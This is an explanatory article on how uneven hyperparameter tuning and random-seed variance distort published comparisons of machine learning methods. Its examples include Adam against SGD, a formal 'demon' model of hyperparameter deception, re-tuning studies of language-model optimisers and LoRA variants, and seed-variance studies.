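For one parameter $\theta$ with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and moves each of them part of the way towards the newest value:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\left(g_t - m_{t-1}\right), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\left(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}\right).$$

It then takes the step

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon},$$

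where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. (This leaves out a correction for the first few steps, when the averages are still close to zero.) The usual value of ε is $10^{-8}$, which prevents division by zero and otherwise has little effect unless the gradients are tiny.

Suppose the gradient stays at 2 for one parameter and at 0.02 for another. With ε at $10^{-8}$, Adam moves both by the same amount, $\alpha$, because it divides each gradient by its own size. With ε at 100, the steps are about $0.0196\alpha$ and $0.0002\alpha$. The first is now 98 times the second, close to the ratio of 100 that SGD would give. Both steps are also much shorter, so the learning rate has to rise with ε to compensate.

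Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, turned this into a general argument. Set $\beta_2 = 0$, so that $\sqrt{v_t}$ is just $|g_t|$, and let the learning rate grow with ε by setting $\alpha = \epsilon\eta$. Adam's step is then

$$\frac{\epsilon \eta\, m_t}{|g_t| + \epsilon} = \frac{\eta\, m_t}{|g_t|/\epsilon + 1} \;\longrightarrow\; \eta\, m_t \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to \infty.$$

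One optimiser includes another if, for every setting of the other, it has settings whose steps come arbitrarily close to the other's, whatever has happened in training so far. Momentum SGD includes plain SGD because setting the momentum to zero gives plain SGD. Adam includes momentum SGD because its settings can be chosen so that its step approaches that of momentum SGD, up to a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb. With good enough tuning, an optimiser that includes another can't do worse on the metric used for tuning.

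That proviso matters because a finite search may never find the right settings. Cawley and Talbot's flexible classifier often had a higher test error than the simple one it included as a special case. Choi and colleagues therefore treated the practical value of their argument as an empirical question.

Using the original code and learning-rate grid for the VGG network, they found again that Adam and RMSProp did worse. They then tuned ε and the momentum setting as well, with 24 trials per optimiser to find a suitable search space and 16 more within it. All four optimisers reached nearly the same test error. But the final range for Adam's ε was $10^6$ to $10^{10}$, where Adam is momentum SGD in all but name, so the algebra all but guarantees a tie. (Whether Adam with such an extreme ε still counts as Adam is a separate question.)

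Another of their experiments is more informative about Adam as people normally use it. In their own setup, Choi and colleagues kept Wilson and colleagues' values for ε and the other optimiser settings, and tuned only the learning rate and its linear decay schedule. This also removed the differences. Adam's poorer result in the original comparison therefore also depended on the decay schedule, even though Wilson and colleagues had tuned one.

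On a different task, predicting the text of *War and Peace*, the ranking reversed. SGD was slightly ahead when Choi and colleagues tuned only the learning rate. When they tuned everything, Adam came first, momentum SGD second and plain SGD last. Across four other tasks, the best values of ε for the adaptive optimisers spanned ten orders of magnitude.

These searches also involved choices. Choi and colleagues gave each optimiser its own search space, based on preliminary runs, and replaced some that had turned out badly. They expect their detailed findings to hold only for similar tasks and tuning methods.

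### When ε matters

The best ε for Adam can differ between tasks. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which traces a language model's outputs to parts of the model, Adam with the default ε did worse than SGD at the level of individual neurons. Tuning ε together with the learning rate closed the gap, and the best ε was $10^{-2}$. But in the language-model training that *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) examined, every ε from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-6}$ gave similar results, and $10^{-3}$ was significantly worse.

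Choi and colleagues also kept the batch size fixed for each task, and warned that larger batches can widen the gaps between optimisers. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) found that SGD lagged behind Adam in training language models, with updates over 100 times smaller even when its learning rate was tuned. But *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that plain SGD, even without momentum, works for language models if the batches are small. The result of a fair comparison at one batch size may therefore not hold at another.

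### Why significance tests gave no warning

Cooper and colleagues repeated the VGG experiment with SGD, heavy ball and Adam. When they searched a grid of learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, Adam had the lowest test accuracy. They then extended the grid to other values of ε. Small values did not help, but with values as high as $10^{12}$ Adam matched the other two. They call such contradictions between searches hyperparameter deception.

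They trained five models for each setting and drew error bars of two standard deviations. By that standard, the first grid gave clear evidence that SGD was better. But these error bars measure how much a configuration's score varies across seeds. Training a thousand models with ε at $10^{-8}$ would estimate the score at $10^{-8}$ more precisely but give no information about $10^{12}$.

The reversal can happen without an extreme hyperparameter. Cooper and colleagues also trained a small language model with heavy ball and with Nesterov momentum, a variant of it. Nesterov won when they searched nine learning rates (1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40), but heavy ball won when they searched only 10, 20, 30 and 40. They repeated each search ten times, and either grid would have looked reasonable in a paper. The coarser grid is part of the finer one, and removing options cannot raise a method's best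 score. So, unless chance variation between runs caused the reversal, Nesterov's best learning rate must have been among the five values the coarser grid left out.

### A demon that runs the searches

Cooper and colleagues describe the problem exactly by borrowing an idea from Descartes, who imagined an evil demon bent on deceiving him. Their demon runs hyperparameter searches and represents the worst that bad luck or wishful thinking could produce, even when the researcher is honest.

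Each search produces a complete log of the code, data, search settings, seeds, running time and results, so anyone could repeat it. The demon chooses the search settings (such as the spacing of a grid or the distributions for random search) and the seeds. It can run as many searches as it likes, erase any logs that don't suit it, and show the researcher the rest.

Without a time limit, the demon could produce almost anything. Cooper and colleagues therefore write $\Diamond_t\, p$ ("$p$ is possible within time $t$") if the demon has a strategy that is certain to make $p$ true eventually and takes at most time $t$ on average. The demon can't predict the random number generator, so it can't look up a lucky seed, but it can keep trying. If a one-day search gives a misleading result 10% of the time, the demon needs ten days on average to get one.

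They write $\mathcal{B}p$ if the researcher concludes $p$ from the logs. The researcher must never conclude both $p$ and its negation $\neg p$ from the same logs, but is free to conclude nothing. A way of drawing conclusions is safe from deception if, for every claim $p$,

$$\neg\left(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p \,\wedge\, \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p\right).$$

In words, the demon must not be able to produce both $p$ and $\neg p$ as conclusions within its time budget. Simply comparing each optimiser's best score fails this condition, because one grid leads to "SGD beats Adam" and the other to the opposite, even though both logs can be accurate and fully reproducible.

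Cooper and colleagues use logic here instead of probability because researchers do not draw their grids at random, and nobody knows what distribution would describe the choice. (A later study of the same dispute instead uses a Gaussian process to model the results across the search space.)

### The sceptical researcher

Call the researcher who compares best scores naive, and write $\mathcal{B}_n$ for this researcher's conclusions. A sceptic, $\mathcal{B}_*$, concludes $p$ only if the naive researcher does and the demon could not have led the naive researcher to the opposite conclusion in time $t$:

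$$\mathcal{B}_*p \equiv \mathcal{B}_n p \wedge \neg\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}_n \neg p.$$

Cooper and colleagues prove by contradiction that the demon cannot deceive the sceptic:

1. Suppose that within time $t$ the demon could make the sceptic conclude $p$, and could also make the sceptic conclude $\neg p$.
2. If the sceptic concludes $p$, then by definition the demon cannot, from that point, lead the naive researcher to $\neg p$ within time $t$.
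3. The demon could not have done so at the start either, because it can always erase its logs and begin again.
4. But if the demon can make the sceptic conclude $\neg p$, the naive researcher concludes $\neg p$ from the same logs. So the demon can lead the naive researcher to $\neg p$ within time $t$ after all, which contradicts step 3.

The proof works for any kind of search, but applying the rule requires knowing everything the demon could achieve, which is rarely practical. Safety alone is also not enough, since a researcher who never concludes anything is perfectly safe. In the optimiser dispute, the sceptic would conclude nothing, because the demon can lead the naive researcher to either conclusion. A useful defence must be practical and allow some conclusions.

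### Defended random search

Cooper and colleagues propose a version based on random search:

1. Run $K \times R$ independent random trials in a single search.
2. Split them into $R$ groups of $K$ trials.
3. Draw the naive conclusion from each group separately.
4. Accept a conclusion only if all $R$ groups agree on it.

Requiring unanimity forces the demon to search longer to support a false claim. If each of 50 groups independently supports the claim with probability 0.9, they all support it with probability $0.9^{50}$, about 0.5%. The demon would have to run the whole search about 194 times on average to get a unanimous result.

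This defence fails if the demon can choose a search distribution that makes every group support $p$, and another that makes every group support $\neg p$. Cooper and colleagues therefore assume that the allowed distributions are similar: no set of configurations may be more than $e^\gamma$ times as probable under one as under another. For a group of $K$ trials, the limit becomes $e^{\gamma K}$. If one allowed distribution often leads to $\neg p$, then every other one must lead to $\neg p$ at least occasionally, so $p$ and $\neg p$ can't both be nearly certain. They prove that the procedure is safe if

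$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\, e^{\gamma K}}{K}},$$

where the demon's budget $t$ is measured in trials. (The printed proof uses the inequality $1/(1+x) \le e^{-x}$, which is the wrong way round, but replacing $e^{-x}$ with $2^{-x}$ repairs the argument and leaves the result unchanged.)

For fixed $K$ and $\gamma$, the number of trials that an honest researcher needs grows only with the square root of the demon's budget. The difficulty is the exponential. With groups of 10 trials and a demon that can afford 10,000, the requirements are:

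| Largest allowed ratio of probabilities, $e^\gamma$ | Groups needed, $R$ | Total trials, $K \times R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical distributions) | 32 | 320 |
| 1.1 | 51 | 510 |
| 1.5 | 241 | 2,410 |
| 2 | 1,012 | 10,120 |
| 9 | about 1.9 million | about 19 million |

At a ratio of 2, the honest researcher needs more trials than the demon has. The guarantee still holds, but only because the demon doesn't have enough trials to produce even one log of the required size. Larger groups increase the number of trials needed. With 60 trials per group, the size of the team's grid, a ratio of 1.1 already requires 13,560 trials.

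The assumption about $\gamma$ is also stricter than it looks. If one researcher's range for a hyperparameter extends beyond another's, some configurations have positive probability in one search and zero in the other, so the ratio is infinite and no number of groups is enough. The theorem therefore does not cover the dispute that motivated it, in which one search fixed ε at its default and another tried enormous values. Suppose every search had to include both small and large values of ε. If one researcher spent 90% of trials on large values and another spent only 10%, the ratio would be at least 9, as in the last row of the table.

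### The defence applied to SGD and Adam

Cooper and colleagues tested a more relaxed version on the VGG task. They first looked for a good range for ε, starting with every power of ten from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{12}$ and narrowing it to between $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$. They then ran 200 random trials for each of the three optimisers. They drew 11 trials at random, took the majority verdict rather than requiring unanimity, and repeated this 10,000 times. They accepted a conclusion only if a chosen share of the verdicts supported it.

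The claim that SGD performs better than Adam failed in 0.788 of the subsamples. That is enough to reject the claim at a threshold of 0.75, but at 0.8 or 0.9 the procedure gives no conclusion. For heavy ball against Adam, the share was 0.832, which meets a threshold of 0.8 but not 0.9. Cooper and colleagues let researchers set the threshold according to how sceptical they want to be, which makes it another researcher degree of freedom.

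The verdicts are also based on comparing individual runs rather than the best of many, so they depend on how wide each search range was. All 200 Adam runs scored between 91.0% and 92.2%, because the first phase had already narrowed the range to good values. Dozens of the heavy-ball runs stayed at 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The order was reversed for the best single runs, which scored 92.4% for heavy ball, 92.3% for SGD and 92.1% for Adam, although these differences are about the size of the standard error of a single score. The test is therefore better evidence about typical configurations from these ranges than about the optimisers at their best.

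Even the full defence guarantees only consistency, and Cooper and colleagues state that it does not guarantee a correct conclusion about which algorithm is truly better. Suppose everyone agreed to fix ε at $10^{-8}$, use the original decay schedule and draw learning rates from similar distributions. Defended random search could then repeatedly find that SGD beats Adam, and no demon bound by the same rules could reach the opposite conclusion within its budget. The finding would still be wrong about Adam with every setting tuned. Cooper and colleagues suggest that Wilson and colleagues might have avoided the contradiction by limiting their claim to small values of ε.

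## Published comparisons repeated with equal tuning

Re-tuning studies re-examine a whole group of published claims, as Choi and colleagues did for the single dispute between SGD and Adam. Researchers put the competing methods into one codebase, tune each with comparable care and check which of the reported advantages remain. If an advantage disappears once the baseline is tuned as carefully as the new method, uneven tuning is the obvious explanation. The models, data and code usually change as well, so they could also be responsible.

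### Faster optimisers and an under-tuned baseline

In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The usual optimiser is AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the parameters directly at each step instead of mixing weight decay into the gradient. Many newer optimisers are claimed to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast, meaning that AdamW needs 1.4 to 2 times as many tokens to reach the same loss.

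In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026, first released in 2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues found that many claims of new optimisers being faster than AdamW relied on a weak baseline. Several papers had taken AdamW's settings from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimiser that was no better than a well-tuned AdamW could therefore appear to be twice as fast.

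They then compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned the hyperparameters in three phases because a full grid search was impractical. AdamW alone had eight hyperparameters to tune, and testing five values of each would have required 390,625 configurations.

1. For six combinations of model size and training length, start near the settings in each optimiser's original paper. Try every listed value of one hyperparameter while holding the others at their current best, and keep a change if it lowers the validation loss by more than 0.003. Repeat for the other hyperparameters until no single change helps.
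2. Identify the hyperparameters that need different values at different scales, and re-tune only those in six more settings with larger models. AdamW has four of them (learning rate, weight decay, batch size and the length of the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises). Muon, one of the newer optimisers, has only the learning rate.
3. Fit a formula to the best values from all twelve settings, and use it to predict good values for the largest models.

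The formula for each hyperparameter is $h(N, D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta$, where $N$ is the number of model parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $\alpha$, $\beta$, $A$ and $B$ are constants to fit. Training length varied from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

To convert losses into speed-ups, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve at each model size that predicts AdamW's loss from the number of training tokens. They used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. If the other optimizer reached some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3×.

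No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest were matrix-based optimisers such as Muon, SOAP and Kron, which transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once, whereas AdamW rescales each parameter separately. The matrix-based optimisers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters, but Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, the lower loss brought no visible practical gain. After the longest training runs, AdamW's model averaged 67.15% on ten benchmarks and Muon's averaged 66.98%.

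Even 1.1× may overstate the saving, because it is measured in tokens rather than time. Wen and colleagues report that a well-implemented matrix-based optimiser adds under 10% to the time per step, which could still cancel most of a 10% gain.

The decline with model size is less certain than the failure of the 2× claims. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues took the settings from the formula. They checked its predictions against a full search only for AdamW, where the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. If the formula worked less well for Muon, poorer tuning would explain part of the decline. The same weakness affects their extrapolation to 7 billion parameters, which predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW.

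The rankings also depended on when the researchers compared the optimisers. Loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate decays, so a comparison halfway through training can give the wrong ranking. Muon was the best optimiser at up to four times the Chinchilla length, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. Small tuning errors also mattered. On one 520-million-parameter model, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over MARS, a variant of AdamW that reduces gradient noise. Using the same settings for every optimiser would also have been unfair, since the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

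A baseline can also be well tuned in one codebase and badly tuned in another. The paper that introduced the optimiser Sophia reported a 2× speed-up over AdamW, whose learning rate was properly tuned. But the paper's code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than with full shuffling. In Wen and colleagues' setting, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

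### A second benchmark with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, asked the same question at about the same time, training 2,900 models in roughly 30,000 hours of GPU time. They agree with Wen and colleagues that weight decay matters and that the learning rate should end very low. But on their largest models, with 720 million parameters, the clear winners were MARS and AdEMAMix, a version of AdamW with a second, longer memory of past gradients. Both beat the matrix-based optimisers, which had come out ahead of MARS in the other study. (Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix.)

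Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, but Semenov and colleagues' results fit this explanation poorly. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning on small models with batches of roughly 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, so they should favour AdEMAMix and MARS, which both smooth out noise. In Semenov and colleagues' experiments, however, MARS did badly with the smallest batches and improved as they grew, and AdEMAMix led the longer runs at every batch size.

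The 720-million-parameter models were trained on batches of a million tokens, so small batches can't directly explain their ranking. Wen and colleagues suggest that tuning does, though they describe this explanation as an initial investigation. Their searches on 520-million-parameter models usually found the best learning rates between 0.004 and 0.008, whereas Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, which they carried over from smaller models and in some cases did not retune. Wen and colleagues also gave Muon a separate learning rate for the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers. Running both sets of search ranges at both batch sizes would test the explanation directly.

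Semenov and colleagues explained another disagreement more directly. The paper that introduced SOAP reported that SOAP beat AdamW, and Wen and colleagues cite it as one of the few that tuned the baseline separately. Semenov and colleagues trained a 583-million-parameter model with a similar batch size and training length, then changed three settings that the SOAP paper had taken from popular code. They let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, raised the weight decay to 0.1, and removed an extra term from the loss. With these changes, AdamW beat SOAP. The earlier researchers had tuned both optimisers, but only around defaults that happened to suit SOAP better.

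They took a shortcut too, tuning at roughly the Chinchilla length and keeping most of the resulting settings for longer runs. When they re-tuned the smallest models for a run eight times as long, AdamW did better with $\beta_2$ at 0.999 than at the widely used 0.95. The learning rate carried over well for most optimisers, so the shortcut was reasonable, but it worked better for some hyperparameters and optimisers than for others.

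### A new variant and a different kind of model

In June 2026, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues) introduced Hyperball, an addition to existing optimisers. Hyperball fixes the size of each weight matrix and each update, whereas weight decay restrains the weights only indirectly. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball achieved a speed-up of 20–30%, counted in tokens, and the lead grew with longer training. Muon without Hyperball gained about 10%, in line with its earlier result at that size.

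The method's inventors produced these results, so they still need the independent re-tuning that the first study gave other people's optimisers. On a public benchmark that counts training steps, Muon with Hyperball reached a loss of 3.2782 in 3,325 steps, barely below the 3.2790 that a tuned version with weight decay reached in the same number. The gain for Adam was larger, at 4,875 steps against 5,625. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, but Wen and colleagues chose the settings for both by hand, a practice that the first study had criticised.

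Hyperball may also make comparisons easier to get right. Its best learning rate varied by a factor of only about 1.4 across models of different width and depth, compared with 2 to 4 for the versions with weight decay. A researcher who tuned the learning rate on a small model and reused it on a large one would therefore lose less performance.

Almost all of these experiments used models that produce text one token after another. Diffusion models instead learn to restore text, images or other data that someone has deliberately corrupted. Researchers had usually trained the text versions with AdamW and passed its settings from one paper to the next. In September, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, gave seven optimisers 50 or 100 trials each on four tasks and retrained every winner with three seeds. Five of the optimisers placed as follows (MARS-M combines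 MARS with Muon):

| Task | AdamW | Muon | MARS-M | SOAP | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Small molecules | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| News sentences | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | training failed |
| Face images | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

On Wikipedia text, the top four optimisers were too close to rank. Other optimisers reliably beat AdamW only on molecules and news sentences. The margin on molecules was at most 0.3%, while on news sentences Muon reached a perplexity of 61.6 and AdamW 68.2. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) The news models trained for only 3% of the usual number of steps and were still improving, so their order may change with longer training.

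The ranking also depended on the metric. For face images, SOAP came fourth on the table's standard measure of image quality but first on the loss that the models were trained to reduce.

Bolatov and colleagues tuned more evenly than most, but ten of the values they selected were at the edge of their grids, which Google's guide describes as a warning sign. For Muon and MARS-M on face images, they widened the grid but did not search the new part. They also ran the trials at a fifth of the full training length, which saves much compute but may select settings that suit short runs.

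### Earlier cases

Re-tuning studies are older than today's language models. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, re-examined three recurrent networks, which read text token by token and carry a memory forward. The oldest was the LSTM, from 1997. The recurrent highway network and a design called NAS, found by automatic search, had both reported better results. On a standard text corpus, the perplexities for models of roughly 25 million parameters were:

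| Network | Earlier published result | After re-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three improved, but the LSTM improved most and went from last to first. Melis and colleagues cannot rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. They think it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a model. A researcher who spends months getting a new method to work tunes it along the way, even without a formal search.

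The LSTM had one advantage in the re-tuning, because Melis and colleagues tried it with one, two and four layers but tried each rival at only one depth. With a single layer each, the LSTM and NAS were practically tied at 59.5 and 59.7. But with 10 million parameters, the single-layer LSTM was ahead by three points, so the extra attempts do not fully explain the LSTM's lead.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven kinds of generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Most reached similar scores with enough random hyperparameter search and restarts. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any of them consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, an early version.

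In *Everyone's a Winner!*, Shehzad and Jannach (2023) deliberately used unequal tuning to compare recommender systems, which predict what a user will want to watch or buy. Almost any model could win when they tuned it and left its rivals untuned.

Training settings can distort a scaling law as well as a ranking. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that with ten times as much compute, a developer should train a model more than five times as large. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the model should be only about three times as large, a result known as the Chinchilla rule. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the earlier law and then corrected it step by step until it agreed with the later one. They counted the compute used by the model's last layer, shortened a warm-up that was too long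 for small models, and tuned the optimiser separately at each scale. Only the last two corrections involved hyperparameters, which had affected small and large models differently.

### One learning rate for ten methods

Retraining all of a large language model is expensive, so people often adapt one with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each selected layer, whose size is controlled by a setting called the rank. Researchers have proposed many variants that they say improve on it, some by 10% or more. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. Only one paper considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

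Lee and colleagues then tuned the original LoRA and nine variants over learning rates spanning three orders of magnitude. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, the best and worst of the ten methods differed by only 0.84 percentage points. The methods' best learning rates varied much more. The best rate for the variant PiSSA, which builds its starting matrices from the strongest components of the model's own weights, was about a tenth of LoRA's.

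The effect is easy to see in the accuracies of another model, with a billion parameters, on mathematics problems:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.0006 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

PiSSA is four and a half points better than LoRA in the first row and more than four points worse in the last, so a comparison based on a single row could favor either method. When each method uses its own best learning rate (0.0006 for LoRA, 0.0002 for PiSSA), they are 0.2 points apart, well within the variation between seeds.

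Lee and colleagues attribute the difference in learning rate to the curvature of the loss. If the loss near the current parameters is bowl-shaped, and $\lambda$ is its curvature in the most sharply curved direction, an efficient learning rate lies between $1/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$. Above $2/\lambda$, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last and training diverges. At the start of training, the curvature is about ten times as high for PiSSA as for LoRA, which matches the tenfold difference in learning rate. For two other variants, the curvature is up to 100 times as high but the best learning rate is only 18 times lower, so the rule predicts the direction of the difference better than its size.

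*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports a similar pattern. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a variant called LoRA-GA solved 64.1% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 52.8% for LoRA. But LoRA's best score over the whole range of learning rates was higher than the best scores of most variants.

The methods still differed somewhat. Lee and colleagues tested only four of the variants on larger models, and at 13 billion parameters the gap between methods reached 1.8 points. Some variants did slightly better than LoRA at low ranks and worse at high ones, while others did the reverse. A gain of one or two points may still be worth having, but it is much smaller than some of the original papers reported.

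### A difference that survived

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, found that one difference remained after re-tuning. They compared eight methods for training a language model on pairs of answers in which one answer is marked as better. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has a setting, $\beta$, that controls how strongly it acts on the preferences. Two others, ORPO and ASFT, had no equivalent of $\beta$ and combined preference training with ordinary training on good answers in a single stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues split both methods into two stages and added a $\beta$, so that they could search the same hyperparameters for all eight, with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates.

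With equal tuning, many of the reported advantages disappeared, but a difference between two families of methods remained. Pairwise methods, including DPO and ORPO, train the model to score the better answer above the worse one. Pointwise methods, including ASFT, raise the better answer's score and lower the worse answer's score separately, regardless of the gap between them. On a model with 8 billion parameters, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. There are 70 ways to choose the top four of eight methods, so this exact split would happen by chance once in 70 times (p = 0.014).

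The same split appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model from another developer, but results for a 3-billion-parameter model were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the choice of family matters mainly for tasks of intermediate difficulty. This finding is more useful for choosing a method than a ranking of eight methods that performed almost equally.

However, the modified ORPO is not quite the published method, because it runs as a second stage after ordinary training. In an experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model, the original one-stage version had a win rate of 14.8% against a reference model, compared with 23.4% for DPO. The two-stage version reached 24.1%, even before the researchers tuned $\beta$. Whether ORPO loses to DPO or ties with it therefore depends on whether the extra stage counts as good tuning or as a new method.

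### What "equal" can mean

The simplest rule is to give every method the same number of trials, which favours methods with fewer hyperparameters. Sixty trials cover a grid of nearly eight values for each of two hyperparameters, but fewer than three values for each of four. Lucic and colleagues accept this advantage and consider it fair because practitioners face the same difficulty. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) followed this reasoning by simulating a person who can train only $k$ models, starting with settings from recent papers and then exploring new ones. An extra penalty term sometimes improved the images, but it was less efficient for a given budget because it added another hyperparameter to tune.

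Giving every method the same compute can give them very different numbers of trials. In Bolatov and colleagues' experiments on face images, a training step with SOAP took 2.9 times as long as one with AdamW, so 50 full-length SOAP trials would take as long as 145 with AdamW. SOAP used only 0.3% more arithmetic operations, but it took much longer because it does much of its extra work in small matrix operations that use a GPU poorly. Matching methods on tokens, time or memory will usually leave them unequal in the other two. Ranganath (2026) notes in *Navigating LLM Valley* that an optimiser may need more tokens but less memory, which leaves room for a larger model.

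Equal search ranges can still favor one method. In the LoRA table, a grid that started at 0.0006 would include LoRA's best learning rate but miss PiSSA's. Either the shared range has to be wide enough for every method, or someone has to choose a separate range for each.

Wen and colleagues tried to equalise the quality of tuning instead of the effort, by continuing each search until no single change helped. Some optimisers then need more runs than others. The search can also stop too early when two hyperparameters depend on each other. Lee and colleagues found that the best learning rate rises with the batch size, so a search that changes one setting at a time could reject both a larger batch and a higher learning rate, even if the two would help together.

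Researchers who repeat a comparison with equal tuning also choose which settings to keep fixed. Lee and colleagues did not tune the learning-rate schedule, the warm-up or the choice of layers that receive LoRA matrices, and they acknowledge that doing so might change the results. The reversal between SOAP and AdamW came from settings of this kind. Like the original win, a tie after re-tuning has therefore been shown only for the search space used.

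The case against a published gain is stronger when the researchers also run the original settings and show which change removes the gain, as Semenov and colleagues did for SOAP and Porian and colleagues did for the older scaling law. Without that step, a tie might result from differences in data or models. People also tend to repeat comparisons in literatures they already distrust, so these studies are a poor guide to how many published gains would survive in general. Lee and colleagues point to a possible exception, a variant called LoRA-One that they did not include among their nine. It reportedly beat LoRA by about 2% even after a thorough search over learning rates.

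## Studies that vary the random seed

With only one run per method, Lee and colleagues could not have found that the gap between tuned LoRA and tuned PiSSA was small enough to be due to chance. To measure how much a score varies by chance, researchers have to train the same configuration several times with different seeds, and a few have done so thousands of times.

### What a seed controls

A training seed usually determines the initial weights, the order of the examples, any random changes to the examples, such as flipping images, and which parts of the network are switched off at each step if dropout is used. In some programs, the same seed also determines how examples are split between the training and test sets. In evaluation, changing the seed can change a language model's answer to the same question if the temperature is above zero.

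"Three seeds" can mean different things in different papers. In *PolERo* (2026), a study of politicians' evasive answers, a new seed changed the data split, the training and the initial weights together. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which concerns models that handle images and text, the seed set the initial weights and dropout, but the code never passed it to the data shuffler, so all three runs saw the examples in the same order. The paper therefore presents its standard deviations as a lower bound.

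### Repeatable runs and typical runs

Publishing the seed helps other people repeat a run, but the score they reproduce may still be unusual. In *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs with the same seed on a simulated hovering task gave learning curves that coincided, while the curves from five runs with different seeds spread widely.

Fixing the seed does not always make a run exactly repeatable. Computers round after each addition, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on their order, and parallel hardware can change that order between runs. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, got different results from different GPU models and software versions, and failed to make one of their five tasks perfectly repeatable. By contrast, Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small networks on one laptop processor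 and reproduced their weights bit for bit.

These hardware effects can be small. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) retrained an image generator 24 times on several GPUs with every seed fixed. The final weights typically differed by 5–6% of their overall size, but image quality hardly changed. The standard deviation of FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better), was 0.047, compared with 0.438 when the seeds varied.

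Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect for language models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran the same models on five computing clusters, and scores on a mathematics competition differed by up to 8%. Some of that difference is probably chance, because the competition has only 30 questions, and even an average over ten seeds has a standard error of nearly two points for some of these models.

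### Early studies of the spread between seeds

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They trained a simulated runner ten times with the same algorithm and hyperparameters, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a difference can arise by chance, but not how often. Still, all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018). Some papers also reported only the best few of their runs.

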